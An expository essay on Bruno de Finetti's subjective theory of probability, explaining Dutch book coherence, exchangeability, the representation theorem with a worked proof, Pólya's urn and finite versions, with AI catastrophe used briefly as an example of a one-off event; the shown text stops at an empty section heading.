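# De Finetti's exchangeability theorem as a substitute for objective chance, and the case of AI catastrophe

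## What was de Finetti trying to do without?

Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) was an Italian mathematician, statistician and actuary who held that every probability is some person's degree of belief. He denied that coins, atoms or the weather have probabilities of their own. Statisticians know him best for his representation theorem about repeated events such as coin tosses. With it, he derived much of what people mean by an "unknown chance" from assumptions about belief alone. The theorem is relevant outside statistics because people also assign probabilities to events that don't belong to an obvious series, such as a catastrophe caused by AI.

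### Credence and chance

Suppose someone has bent a coin. "The probability of heads" could then mean either a credence or an objective chance. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who has never handled the coin and sees no reason to favour either side might have credence 0.5 in heads. An objective chance would be a probability that belongs to the coin and the way of tossing it, whatever anyone believes. If such a chance exists, the bend has presumably moved it away from 0.5, and the person with credence 0.5 does not know its value.

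One forecaster has credence 0.7 that it will rain in London tomorrow, and a colleague with the same charts has 0.6. De Finetti denied that there is also a third number, the chance of rain, to which one of these credences is closer. He also denied that there is such a number for the coin. Most people want to say that the coin has one, since anyone can toss it a thousand times and count. It is harder to say what the number would be for rain tomorrow, since tomorrow happens only once.

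Believers in objective chance have given different accounts of it. The mathematician Richard von Mises championed the frequency view, on which a probability is the relative frequency of an outcome in a long series of trials, meaning events that someone chooses to group together. In the 1950s the philosopher Karl Popper developed the propensity view, on which a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, reads de Finetti as holding that no objective interpretation made sense. De Finetti also rejected the milder idea that credences are guesses about objective probabilities. This made his task much harder, because ordinary statistics seems to consist of such guesses.

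### Betting prices and coherence

If probability is belief, there has to be a way to measure belief, and de Finetti used bets. *The subjective theory* (Gillies 2000) explains the procedure with two characters, Ms A and Mr B. Mr B names a price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow. Ms A then decides whether to sell him such tickets or buy them from him, and how many. Since he doesn't know which she will choose when he names the price, he gains nothing by setting it higher or lower than he thinks the ticket is worth, so a price of 70p reveals a credence of 0.7. The stakes have to be small enough not to hurt him and large enough to make him think. De Finetti ran the exercise on Italian football results with his students and the porter, who knew the most about football and nearly always did best.

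The price measures the belief, as a thermometer measures temperature. Many philosophers have taken de Finetti to mean that a credence is a disposition to bet. Berkovitz argues against this, and one of his points seems decisive. De Finetti worried that people might value money unevenly, or might hide their opinions from a cunning opponent. Neither worry makes sense if the price is the credence, because then the price could not differ from the credence.

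Credences are coherent when they do not commit their holder to bets that lose whatever happens. Suppose Mr B prices the ticket on rain at 70p and a ticket on no rain at 40p. Ms A sells him both for £1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay £1, so he loses 10p whether or not it rains. If he had priced them at 60p and 30p, Ms A would have bought both for 90p and collected £1. She can guarantee herself a profit unless his prices add up to £1. If they do, her gains with and without rain, weighted by Mr B's credence in each outcome, add up to zero, so they cannot both be positive. Gamblers call a set of bets with a guaranteed winner a Dutch book.

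A similar argument covers bets that are refunded unless some condition is met. Suppose Mr B has credence 0.5 that the bent coin lands heads on the first toss, and credence 0.6 that it lands heads on the second if the first is heads. Then his credence in two heads must be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If he says 0.4 instead, Ms A can sell him a £1 ticket on two heads for 40p. She then buys two tickets from him. One costs 60p and pays £1 if the second toss is heads, but is refunded if the first is tails. The other costs 30p and pays 60p if the first toss is heads. She makes 10p whether the coin lands heads twice, heads then tails, or tails first. A person who sticks to his conditional prices learns from what he sees according to this multiplication rule.

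De Finetti and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey independently reached the general result that betting prices are coherent if and only if they obey the axioms of probability. John Maynard Keynes had held that probabilities are logical relations between statements, which a sufficiently gifted mind can perceive. Ramsey replied that he did not perceive them. The betting argument gave subjectivists a justification for the axioms that doesn't require perceiving such relations, since the axioms follow from the wish to avoid a certain loss.

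However, the rules allow very different credences. Credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain are coherent, and so are 0.01 and 0.99. The philosopher Alan Hájek has complained that such a theory permits states of mind that people would normally call crazy. Berkovitz answers that de Finetti expected people to form their credences by reasoning rigorously from all the information they have. That is a persuasive account of what de Finetti wanted, but the betting argument doesn't require people to reason this way, and two careful people can still end up with different credences.

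### The unknown probability

Statisticians commonly describe tosses of a bent coin as "independent with an unknown probability". Tosses are independent when learning how some of them came out makes no difference to the probabilities of the others. This description can explain how someone reasonably learns from experience. A statistician might think that θ, the coin's chance of heads, is either 0.8 or 0.2, and find the two equally credible. Her credence in heads on the first toss is then 0.5. Her credence in heads on both of the first two tosses is the average of 0.8² and 0.2², which is 0.34. Dividing 0.34 by 0.5 gives 0.68, her credence in a second head once she has seen the first. After a hundred heads in a row, she is almost certain that θ is 0.8, and her credence in heads on the next toss is about 0.8.

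De Finetti could not accept this account. He thought the coin has no objective chance of heads, so θ does not refer to anything the statistician could be ignorant of. He also could not treat θ as something to bet on. As Berkovitz stresses, he allowed probabilities only for statements that someone could verify, and no number of tosses that anyone could observe would settle whether θ is 0.8 or 0.79. He called the usual definition of independent events with a fixed but unknown probability "nebulous and unsatisfactory".

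The obvious repair, dropping the word "unknown" and saying only that the tosses are independent, each with credence 0.5 in heads, is coherent but makes it impossible to learn from past tosses. By the multiplication rule, credence in a hundred heads is 0.5^100 and credence in a hundred and one heads is 0.5^101. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.5, so a person with these credences who has just watched the coin land heads a hundred times must still price the next toss at 50p. Starting from 0.6 or 0.9 would only fix the price at 60p or 90p instead. Nobody thinks about a bent coin like this, and a theory of probability that offered nothing better could not explain why anyone collects data.

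If the statistician considered the tosses independent, her credence in two heads would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but it is 0.34. The tosses would be independent for someone who knew θ, but neither she nor anyone else who has to bet knows it, so for them each toss is evidence about the others. De Finetti therefore needed to describe this dependence in terms of the tosses and a person's credences about them, without mentioning θ.

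De Finetti's substitute for objective chance was a judgement that most people make about a coin without noticing. Events are exchangeable for a person when her credence in any pattern of outcomes depends only on how many of each kind there are, not on their order. For example, she finds heads-heads-tails as credible as tails-heads-heads. De Finetti proved that someone with such credences about an unending series of tosses must reason as if every toss had the same unknown chance of heads.

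### From Bologna to Paris

De Finetti developed his subjective theory of probability very young. He took his degree in Milan in 1927 without having attended a course in probability, and went to work at the central statistical institute in Rome. An article on Mendelian heredity had drawn him to the subject. According to Gillies, de Finetti said he had written out a complete subjective theory by April 1928. That same year he presented his results on exchangeable events to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna. Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996) report in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* that Maurice Fréchet, Aleksandr Khinchin and Jerzy Neyman particularly liked the talk. His main papers on the foundations followed in 1930 and 1931. In *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, Mundici (2021) dates the Dutch book theorem to 1931.

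Ramsey wrote his paper on subjective probability in 1926, but it came out only in 1931, the year after he died, so de Finetti published first. De Finetti seems not to have read Ramsey until after 1937. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson had the concept of exchangeability before de Finetti did.

The ideas reached a wider public through lectures that de Finetti gave at the Institut Henri Poincaré in Paris in 1935. The institute's journal published them in 1937 as "La prévision: ses lois logiques, ses sources subjectives". An English translation, "Foresight: Its Logical Laws, Its Subjective Sources", appeared in 1964. The subtitle is a fair summary of the theory, in which each person supplies their own probabilities, subject to laws that follow from coherence.

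### "Probability does not exist"

The slogan "Probability does not exist" came much later, in de Finetti's preface to the 1974 English edition of his *Theory of Probability*. He put the sentence in capitals, called it his thesis, and admitted that it was a little provocative. He then grouped objective probability with things that people had to stop believing in before they could think scientifically, such as phlogiston, the cosmic ether, and fairies and witches. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers reproduces the passage in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*.

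Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "Probability Does Not Exist"*, says that de Finetti was denying only that probability is a property of the world. People still have credences and act on them, and the mathematics of probability applies to those credences. Costa says that readers routinely take the sentence as a rejection of probability altogether. It looks like one out of context, but that would be an odd position for someone who had spent almost fifty years on the subject.

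The slogan does not depend on determinism either. De Finetti's example was a table of digits. A person who does not know the digits is in the same position when forecasting them whether they are random or are the 2001st to 3000th decimal places of π, which are fixed and which a computer could print. The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys disagreed about such cases. He thought that the 10,000th digit of e either is a 5 or is not, and that a probability of 0.1 is out of place. Wagenmakers asks in reply why one should have to take all of mathematics as given when forecasting a digit, but not all of physics when forecasting a coin. This reply favours de Finetti, at least for coins. It helps him less with the case that Gillies picks out as a problem for subjectivists, the probability that an atom of some isotope of uranium will decay within a year. That probability looks like a fact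 of physics, and more knowledge would not obviously eliminate it.

In the same preface, de Finetti criticized the rival theories, in a passage that Wagenmakers quotes in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part IV)*. He wrote that frequency theorists have to assume that their trials are equally probable and independent, but cannot explain in terms of frequency what either term means for a single event. Exchangeability gave him the results they wanted without that assumption. He kept the old definitions, which he thought useless in themselves, as "valid auxiliary devices" within the subjective theory. A subjectivist can still talk about the chance of heads if she can say which credences the phrase stands for.

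The statistician David Spiegelhalter has recently defended a similar position. In a passage reproduced in *Why probability probably doesn't exist* (2025), he says that numerical probabilities are constructed from judgements and often doubtful assumptions, and that in most circumstances they do not even estimate some underlying "true" quantity.

If talk of chance is shorthand for credences about repeated events, it is easy to spell out for a coin, which can be tossed many times. But suppose one person puts the probability of AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent loss of human control caused by AI, at 2 per cent and another puts it at 20. Each may suspect the other of being far from the true figure, but neither can point to a series of earlier cases, so it is unclear what "the true probability of AI catastrophe" stands for.

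## What does the representation theorem say, and why is it true?

De Finetti's theorem turns the judgement that order is irrelevant into a formula that gives "unknown chance" an exact meaning in terms of credences.

### Exchangeability

Three tosses can come out in eight ways, from HHH to TTT. To be coherent, a person's credences in these patterns must do little more than add up to 1. If she considers the tosses exchangeable, she must also give HHT, HTH and THH the same credence, since each has two heads, and likewise HTT, THT and TTH. The statistician who thought the chance of heads was either 0.8 or 0.2 satisfies this condition. Her credence in HHT is the average of 0.8² × 0.2 and 0.2² × 0.8, which is 0.08, as is her credence in every other pattern with both heads and tails. Her credence is 0.26 in HHH and 0.26 in TTT. Someone who had never heard of objective chance could have the same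 eight credences.

Not every coherent person finds tosses exchangeable. If Mr B thinks the person tossing the coin is learning to make it land heads, he will have more credence in THH than in HHT.

For the general definition, let X₁, X₂ and so on equal 1 if the trial is a success and 0 if it is a failure, and write Cr for a person's credence. Her credences about n trials are exchangeable if

Cr(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = Cr(X₁ = y₁, …, Xₙ = yₙ)

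whenever the list y₁, …, yₙ is a rearrangement of the list x₁, …, xₙ. Credences about an unending series are exchangeable if this holds for every n.

It follows that her credence in success is the same for every trial, and her credence that two trials both succeed is the same for every pair. The statistician's credence in heads is 0.5 for both the first toss and the ninetieth, and her credence that both land heads is 0.34. For her, one head makes another more credible, but with other exchangeable trials, one success can make another less credible. In a shuffled pack, the first and second cards each have probability 4/52 of being an ace, but if the first is an ace, the probability that the second is also an ace falls to 3/51.

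Exchangeability reduces the number of credences a person has to settle for n yes-or-no trials from 2ⁿ − 1 to n, as Poirier (2010) points out in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*. For ten tosses, that is 10 credences instead of 1,023. These can be the credences in heads on the first toss, on the first two tosses, and so on up to all ten. The rest follow by subtraction. For instance, the statistician's credence in HHT is her credence in HH minus her credence in HHH, or 0.34 − 0.26 = 0.08.

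Exchangeability describes a person's opinions about the coin, so it can stop holding even if the coin stays the same. If she learns that a conjuror made the fourth toss, she may well stop thinking that order is irrelevant. Poirier quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman and his co-authors as saying that, in practice, ignorance implies exchangeability. That is a little worrying, because people can then judge trials exchangeable just because they know little about them.

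### The theorem

Suppose that a person's credences about an unending series of yes-or-no trials are exchangeable. Then there is exactly one mixing distribution μ such that, for every sequence with h successes and t failures in a given order,

Cr(the sequence) = ∫₀¹ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dμ(θ).

The left-hand side is a credence about observable outcomes. On the right, θ ranges over the numbers from 0 to 1, and θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ is the credence someone would have in the sequence if she considered the trials independent and had credence θ in success on each. With θ = 0.8, for example, HHT gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. The mixing distribution μ gives the possible values of θ weights that add up to 1, and the integral is the weighted average. The statistician's μ puts half its weight on 0.8 and half on 0.2, so her integral is an ordinary average of two numbers. Another person's μ might be spread over the whole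 range from 0 to 1, which is why the ​formula needs an integral.

It is easy to show that credences which are averages of this kind are exchangeable, because the order of the factors doesn't affect a product. Fritz, Gonda and Perrone (2021) explain in *De Finetti's Theorem in Categorical Probability* that the hard half is the converse, that every exchangeable set of credences about an unending series arises in this way. Textbook Bayesian statistics starts by assuming an unknown parameter and a prior distribution over it, whereas here, as Poirier stresses, the distribution follows from exchangeability. The economist David Kreps thought this important enough to call the result the fundamental theorem of statistical inference.

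If μ puts all its weight on 0.5, the tosses are independent for her and she cannot learn about later tosses from earlier ones. If μ puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1, she is certain that all the tosses will come out alike, so she can infer the rest from a single toss. Most people's opinions about a bent coin are between these extremes.

### The proof

The proof uses an imagined urn from which balls are drawn. *De Finetti's Gambit* (Schwarz, 2025) gives a short version, and McGill University's course notes, *The de Finetti Representation Theorem* (2023), give the details. The example throughout is the pattern HHT, but the proof doesn't depend on the pattern being this short.

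**The first step is to put the pattern in a longer series.** Suppose someone is going to toss the coin N times, where N is much larger than 3, and let S be the total number of heads. She doesn't know S, but she has a credence in each possible value. By the rules of probability, her credence in HHT on the first three tosses is the average of her credences in HHT given each value of S, weighted by her credence in that value.

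**Step 2: count arrangements.** Suppose N is 10 and she learns that S is 6. Six heads can be arranged among ten tosses in 210 ways, and because her credences are exchangeable, she gives each arrangement the same credence. Of these, 35 begin with HHT, since the other four heads can fall anywhere in the remaining seven places. Her credence in HHT is therefore 35/210, or 1/6. This is also the probability of drawing white, white, black without replacement from an urn with six white balls and four black ones: 6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 = 1/6. In general, once she knows S, her credences about the first n tosses match the probabilities for n draws without replacement from an urn of N balls, S of them white. The argument doesn't require an actual urn or any facts about coins.

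**Step 3: enlarge the urn.** If she replaced each ball before drawing the next, the answer would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 rather than 1/6. But with 600 white balls in an urn of 1,000, drawing without replacement gives 0.1442, because removing two or three balls hardly changes the proportions. For a pattern of fixed length n, the difference disappears as N grows. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, gives an upper bound on the error proportional to n/N, which matters for series that end. For large N, then, her credence in HHT is very nearly the average of R²(1 − R), weighted by her credences about R, where R = S/N is the proportion of heads in the whole series.

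**Step 4: let N grow without limit.** Let μ_N be her credences about the proportion of heads in N tosses. For the statistician, μ₁₀ has two broad humps, around 0.2 and 0.8. By N = 1,000 almost all the weight is within 0.04 of one of those two numbers, and in the limit there are two spikes. Other people's credences may not follow such a simple pattern, but by a result of Eduard Helly's, some infinite selection from μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on converges to a limiting distribution, μ. Her credence in HHT is the same for every N, so it equals the limit of the averages over the selected μ_N, which is ∫θ²(1 − θ) dμ(θ). The same reasoning works for any other pattern, with the same μ.

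We still have to show that μ is unique. If the pattern is k heads in a row, the formula becomes ∫θᵏ dμ(θ), the k-th moment of μ. The statistician's credences in longer and longer runs of heads therefore fix all the moments, which begin 0.5, 0.34, 0.26. Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, bases his whole proof on moments and does not use the urn. Two different distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 cannot have the same moments, because the moments fix the average of every polynomial, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on the interval as closely as one likes. So μ is unique, and the whole sequence of distributions μ_N converges to it, since any subsequence that converges must converge to μ.

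The theorem is about unending series because steps 3 and 4 need N to grow without limit. Nobody could observe such a series to the end, so it may seem an odd basis for a theory of observable events. Schwarz's version makes this less of a problem, because it requires only that the person's credences put no upper bound on the length of the series, and that learning its length would not change her credences about the first few outcomes.

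By the time he spoke in Bologna, de Finetti had a first proof that used characteristic functions, which describe a distribution by averaging waves over it. Mundici notes that he abandoned them in all his later papers on the subject. There are now many proofs, and a computer has checked three of them. Freer (2026), in *Three Roads to de Finetti's Theorem in Lean 4*, describes how he wrote these three in Lean, a language whose software accepts a proof only if every step follows. He finished the library of more than 42,000 lines in three months, with extensive use of Claude and GPT models. The three proofs reach the same intermediate result by different routes, which gave him a cross-check on the work.

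Freer's theorem also covers trials with more than two possible outcomes, such as measurements of length. The mixing distribution gives weights to whole probability distributions instead of to single numbers θ. Poirier doubts that the fully general version is much use in practice, since it is hard to have opinions about every possible distribution. For yes-or-no events, we only need opinions about the single number θ.

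### Why it looks like chance

People who toss a coin many times find that the proportion of heads settles down, and this is one of the main reasons for thinking that the coin has a chance of heads. Someone with exchangeable credences expects the same thing. Let R_m be the proportion of heads in the first m tosses and R_N the proportion in the first N, where N is larger. Let q₁ be her credence in heads on one toss and q₂ her credence in heads on two. Multiplying out the square and using exchangeability gives her expectation of the squared difference between the proportions:

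E(R_m − R_N)² = (q₁ − q₂)(1/m − 1/N).

For the statistician, q₁ − q₂ is 0.5 − 0.34 = 0.16. The formula gives about 0.0016 between the hundredth toss and the ten-thousandth, so she expects the proportion to move by roughly 0.04. She expects it to move by only about 0.004 between the ten-thousandth and the millionth. The calculation uses only her credences about one toss and about two, without θ.

A stronger result, the strong law of large numbers, implies that she has credence 1 that the proportion of heads converges to some limit. Her credence that the limit lies between, say, 0.6 and 0.7 is the weight that μ gives to that range. We can therefore interpret θ as the long-run frequency of heads, without invoking chance, and μ as her credences about that frequency.

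However, Poirier points out that the theorem commits a person only to believing that the limit exists, and in the physical world it may not. A coin could land heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, with each run twice as long as the one before. The proportion of heads would then swing between about one third and two thirds for ever. Someone with exchangeable credences has credence 1 that this won't happen, but neither logic nor physics rules it out.

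The theorem also explains how she learns. Suppose she has seen h heads and t tails. By the multiplication rule, her credence in heads on the next toss is her credence in the whole longer sequence divided by her credence in what she has already seen:

∫θʰ⁺¹(1 − θ)ᵗ dμ(θ) ÷ ∫θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dμ(θ).

This is the average of θ under a new set of weights. To get them, she multiplies the old weight on each θ by θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ and rescales so that the total is 1. The new weights also give the correct credence in any longer pattern of future tosses. This procedure is Bayes' rule, applied as if θ were an unknown quantity and μ were her credence about it. After one head, the statistician's weights of 0.5 on each value become 0.8 on θ = 0.8 and 0.2 on θ = 0.2. Her credence in another head is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, the same figure as before.

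Believers in objective chance use the same rule, but Schwarz points out that they need additional assumptions to get it. They have to assume that the tosses are independent given the chance, and that a person who knew the chance of heads would adopt it as her credence in heads (a form of the Principal Principle). De Finetti did not have to assume either, because both are built into the expression θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ, which he derived from exchangeability. This gives the subjectivist all the usual arithmetic, but whether it makes objective chance unnecessary is a further question.

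### Two people with one coin

Suppose Mr B's mixing distribution is uniform, meaning that it gives equal weight to ranges of θ of equal width. His credence in a particular sequence of n tosses with h heads and t tails is then

∫₀¹ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dθ = h! t!/(n + 1)!

where h! means h × (h − 1) × … × 1. For seven heads and three tails in a given order, this comes to 1/1,320. For the same ten tosses followed by another head, it is 1/1,980. Dividing gives his credence in a head on the eleventh toss after seven heads in ten, which is 1,320/1,980, or 8/12. The general formula is the rule of succession: after r successes in n trials, the credence in success on the next is (r + 1)/(n + 2).

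A uniform μ can also be described in terms of outcomes. There are 120 ways of getting seven heads in ten tosses, so Mr B's credence in seven heads in some order is 120/1,320, or 1/11. He has the same credence in every other total from 0 to 10. According to Poirier, Thomas Bayes recommended this assumption in the eighteenth century. Mr B can therefore check whether a uniform μ represents his credences without thinking about θ, by asking whether he would bet on all the totals at the same price.

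Ms A suspects that the coin favours tails, and her μ is a Beta(2,8) distribution. A Beta(a,b) distribution gives values near θ a weight proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, so Mr B's uniform distribution is Beta(1,1). Beta distributions are convenient because Bayes' rule just adds the number of heads to a and the number of tails to b. The average of θ under Beta(a,b) is a/(a + b), so after r heads in n tosses the credence in another head is (a + r)/(a + b + n). Ms A's credence in heads starts at 2/10. After seven heads in ten tosses, it is 9/20 and Mr B's is 8/12. She behaves as if she had already seen two heads in ten tosses before these, and he as if he had seen one head in two.

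The table gives their credences in heads on the next toss as the record grows, along with those of the statistician who allows only 0.2 and 0.8.

| | Before any toss | After 7 heads in 10 | After 70 in 100 | After 700 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr B, uniform μ | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.700 |
| Ms A, Beta(2,8) | 0.200 | 0.450 | 0.655 | 0.695 |
| The statistician, 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.798 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

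Mr B and Ms A disagree by about 0.2 after ten tosses, and by less than 0.005 after a thousand. They converge because, for each value of θ, the record multiplies both their weights by the same factor, which is largest where θ equals the observed frequency. After seven heads in ten, the weight near 0.7 has grown relative to the weight near 0.6 by a factor of only 1.24. After 700 in 1,000, it has grown by a factor of more than two billion, and their initial weights near 0.6 and 0.7 no longer matter.

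The statistician never comes to agree with them, because her μ gives no weight to anything near 0.7, and zero multiplied by two billion is still zero. She ends up certain of 0.8, the closer fit of the two values she allows, and another million tosses with 70 per cent heads would not change her mind. For two people to converge, each person's μ must give some weight to every interval around the observed frequency, however narrow. They must also both judge the tosses exchangeable and see the same record.

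The condition guarantees that agreement will come eventually, but not that it will come soon. If Ms A's distribution were Beta(200,800), she would still start at 0.2, but she would need 700 heads in 1,000 tosses to reach 900/2,000, or 0.45, which she reached in ten tosses with Beta(2,8).

### A run of failures

With a uniform μ, the credence in n failures in a row is

∫₀¹ (1 − θ)ⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 1).

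The rule of succession gives the same answer one toss at a time. Mr B's credence in tails on the first toss is 1/2. After one tail his credence in another is 2/3, and after two it is 3/4. The product of the first n of these credences, 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, is 1/(n + 1), so his credence in ten tails in a row is 1/11. Someone who considered the tosses independent, with credence 0.5 in tails on each, would have credence 1/1,024 in the same run. Ms A, who expected tails from the start, has credence 0.21.

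If the first n tosses all land tails, Mr B's credence in heads on the next toss is 1/(n + 2), which shrinks with each tail but never reaches zero. After a hundred tails it is slightly under 1 per cent, and his credence that at least one of the next hundred tosses will land heads is almost 0.5. He is also certain that the coin will land heads eventually, because his initial credence that the first n tosses all land tails is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero as n grows. Many people who choose a uniform distribution to express ignorance probably don't realize that it commits them to such a strong opinion.

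Suppose instead that Mr B thinks the coin may have tails on both sides. He puts half his weight on θ = 0 and distributes the other half uniformly. After a hundred tails, the weight on θ = 0 has grown to 101/102. His credence in heads on the next toss is then 1/102 × 1/102, or about 0.01 per cent. With the uniform distribution alone, it would have been about 1 per cent. The two credences have converged in the sense that both are close to zero, but they still differ by a factor of about a hundred, which matters a great deal if the event being predicted is rare and has large consequences.

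### Pólya's urn

Exchangeability does not require anything about the coin to stay fixed during the tosses, although the phrase "same unknown chance" suggests that it does. The mathematician George Pólya's urn is a counterexample. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. After each random draw, the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. Every draw therefore changes the contents of the urn, and every red ball drawn makes red more likely next time.

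Red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, which is 1/12. Red, black, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12, and so does black, red, red. Order doesn't matter in longer sequences either. The denominators are always 2, 3, 4 and so on, because the urn gains one ball per draw. The numerators for the reds are 1, 2, 3 and so on, wherever the reds fall in the sequence, and the same is true for the blacks. A sequence of n draws with h reds and t blacks, where n = h + t, therefore has probability h! t!/(n + 1)!.

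That is Mr B's formula. A person who knows how Pólya's urn works has the same credences about its draws as Mr B has about the coin, and her mixing distribution is uniform. The rule of succession gives the fraction of red balls in the urn. After seven reds in ten draws, for example, the urn contains 12 balls, of which 8 are red. If the urn starts with *a* red balls and *b* black ones, the mixing distribution is Beta(*a*, *b*), as *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn* (2021) sets out. Ms A's credences about the coin fit an urn that starts with two red balls and eight black.

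Mr B thinks that early tosses are evidence about later ones but don't affect them. In the urn, early draws do affect later ones. Yet no record of the colours drawn, however long, could distinguish a Pólya urn from a coin whose unknown bias had a uniform distribution, because any given sequence is as probable from the urn as from the coin. The proportion of red balls in the urn approaches a limit, and the theorem allows a person to reason as if that limit were a fixed chance that had been there from the start. But the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and nothing about it then favours a limit of 0.3 over one of 0.9, so the limit depends largely on the early draws.

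This behaviour is unusual, and most processes that change as they go along will not look like a coin with a fixed chance. If a person instead adds a ball of the opposite colour after each draw, the order of the draws matters. Red, red, black then has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4, or 1/8, while red, black, red has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 2/4, or 1/6. Robin Pemantle, in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, writes that the exchangeability of Pólya's draws "appears to be a stroke of luck". Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1987), in *Exchangeable Urn Processes*, proved that in a wide class of urns, the draws are exchangeable only if the urn is Pólya's, the draws are independent with a constant probability, or the urn gives the same colour every time.

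## What if the series is finite, or the order matters?

De Finetti's theorem applies to infinite series. Pólya's urn can produce one, because it gains a ball with every draw, but an ordinary urn runs out if the balls aren't replaced.

### An urn with two balls

Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and someone draws both without replacement. A person who knows this has credence 1/2 in red then black, 1/2 in black then red, and zero in two reds or two blacks. Her credences are exchangeable because the only two patterns that are rearrangements of each other get the same credence.

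However, no mixing distribution μ fits them. Let θ be the as-if chance of red. Her credences in two reds and in two blacks would have to equal the averages of θ² and (1 − θ)², respectively. The first average is zero only if μ puts all its weight on θ = 0, and the second only if μ puts all its weight on θ = 1, so they can't both be zero. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, trace the example to Diaconis.

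The formula does work for this urn if some of the weights can be negative. *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors* (2014) gives a solution with weights of −5/8 on θ = 0 and on θ = 1, and 9/8 on θ = 1/3 and on θ = 2/3. The weights add up to 1, and the average of θ² is −5/8 + 9/8 × 1/9 + 9/8 × 4/9, which is zero as required. But −5/8 can't be a credence, because someone who had it would pay 62.5p to get rid of a ticket that might win £1 and could never lose her money. Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, calls the general theorem with negative weights "a mathematical curiosity", which seems fair.

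### The limit on negative correlation

In the two-ball urn, drawing red makes it impossible to draw red again. To see how much of this behaviour a longer series allows, let q₁ be a person's credence in success on one trial, and q₂ her credence in success on two. If q₁ is not 0 or 1, the correlation between any two of her exchangeable events is

ρ = (q₂ − q₁²)/(q₁ − q₁²).

This is zero if she considers the two events independent, and positive if one success would make her think the other more likely. For the statistician who thought the coin's chance of heads was 0.8 or 0.2, it is (0.34 − 0.25)/(0.5 − 0.25), or 0.36. For the two-ball urn it is −1.

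Now let S be the number of successes in N exchangeable trials. The variance of S is her expectation of the squared distance between S and its average. It is the sum of N terms for the single trials and N(N − 1) terms for the pairs:

Var(S) = N(q₁ − q₁²) + N(N − 1)(q₂ − q₁²) = N(q₁ − q₁²)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

An average of squares can't be negative, so

ρ ≥ −1/(N − 1).

The correlation reaches this limit when she is certain what S will be. She knows a shuffled pack has four aces among its 52 cards, so the correlation between an ace on one draw and an ace on another is −1/51.

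A finite exchangeable series is extendible if it could be the beginning of exchangeable series of every greater length. The inequality then has to hold for every N, and since −1/(N − 1) tends to zero, extendible events cannot be negatively correlated. One success can therefore never lower her credence in another. The same result follows from the theorem, because q₂ − q₁² is the average of θ² minus the square of the average of θ, which is the variance of θ under μ, and a variance cannot be negative. The correlation is larger when she is less sure of the as-if chance.

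Some exchangeable series can be extended only to a limited length while remaining exchangeable. For example, two events with a correlation of −0.1 can belong to an exchangeable series of at most eleven events. Cifarelli and Regazzini report that de Finetti returned to exchangeability in 1969 to ask how far a given finite series can be extended.

Ruling out negative correlation is not enough to make a series extendible. Suppose a conjuror guarantees an even number of heads in three tosses, and a person has credence 1/4 in each of TTT, HHT, HTH and THH. These credences are exchangeable, and any two of the tosses are independent for her. If μ existed, it would therefore have zero variance and put all its weight on 0.5, and her credence in HHH would be 1/8, but it is 0 because the conjuror's guarantee rules out three heads.

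### The beginning of a long series

These failures matter much less for a few trials from a long series. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, which gave the error bound for the urn step of the proof, covers the first k of N exchangeable events. If each event has c possible outcomes, a person's credences about those k events are within a variation distance of 2ck/N from some average of independent trials. For yes-or-no events, the bound is 4k/N. Gavalakis and colleagues define this distance as twice the largest difference between the person's credence in any statement about the k events and its probability under the average, so that difference is at most 2k/N.

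For the first ten of a thousand tosses, the gap is at most 20/1,000, or 0.02. A person who used the formula to price £1 tickets on those ten tosses would misprice each by at most 2p. The error is often much smaller. If she is certain that exactly 500 of the thousand tosses land heads, her credence in five heads among the first ten is 0.2473, and the formula with θ = 0.5 gives 0.2461. Diaconis and Freedman also showed that the rate k/N cannot be improved in general. For the first 500 of the thousand tosses, the bound on the gap is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

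Diaconis (1977), in *Finite forms of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeability*, had already explained the failure of the exact theorem geometrically. For two tosses, we can draw exchangeable credences as points in a triangle whose corners represent certainty of two heads, of one head and one tail, and of two tails. The points that have a mixing distribution fill two thirds of the triangle. If we keep only the points that belong to an exchangeable series of N tosses, the share without a mixing distribution falls to 1/(N + 1), which is about 1 per cent when N = 100.

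The approximate theorem arguably suits de Finetti's philosophy better than the exact one. Gavalakis and colleagues point out that the natural mixing distribution for a finite series is the μ_N of the proof. In a series of a thousand tosses, θ = 0.8 then means 800 heads, which anyone can count, unlike an unknown chance. Using this distribution introduces a small error into the formula.

### The whole of a finite series

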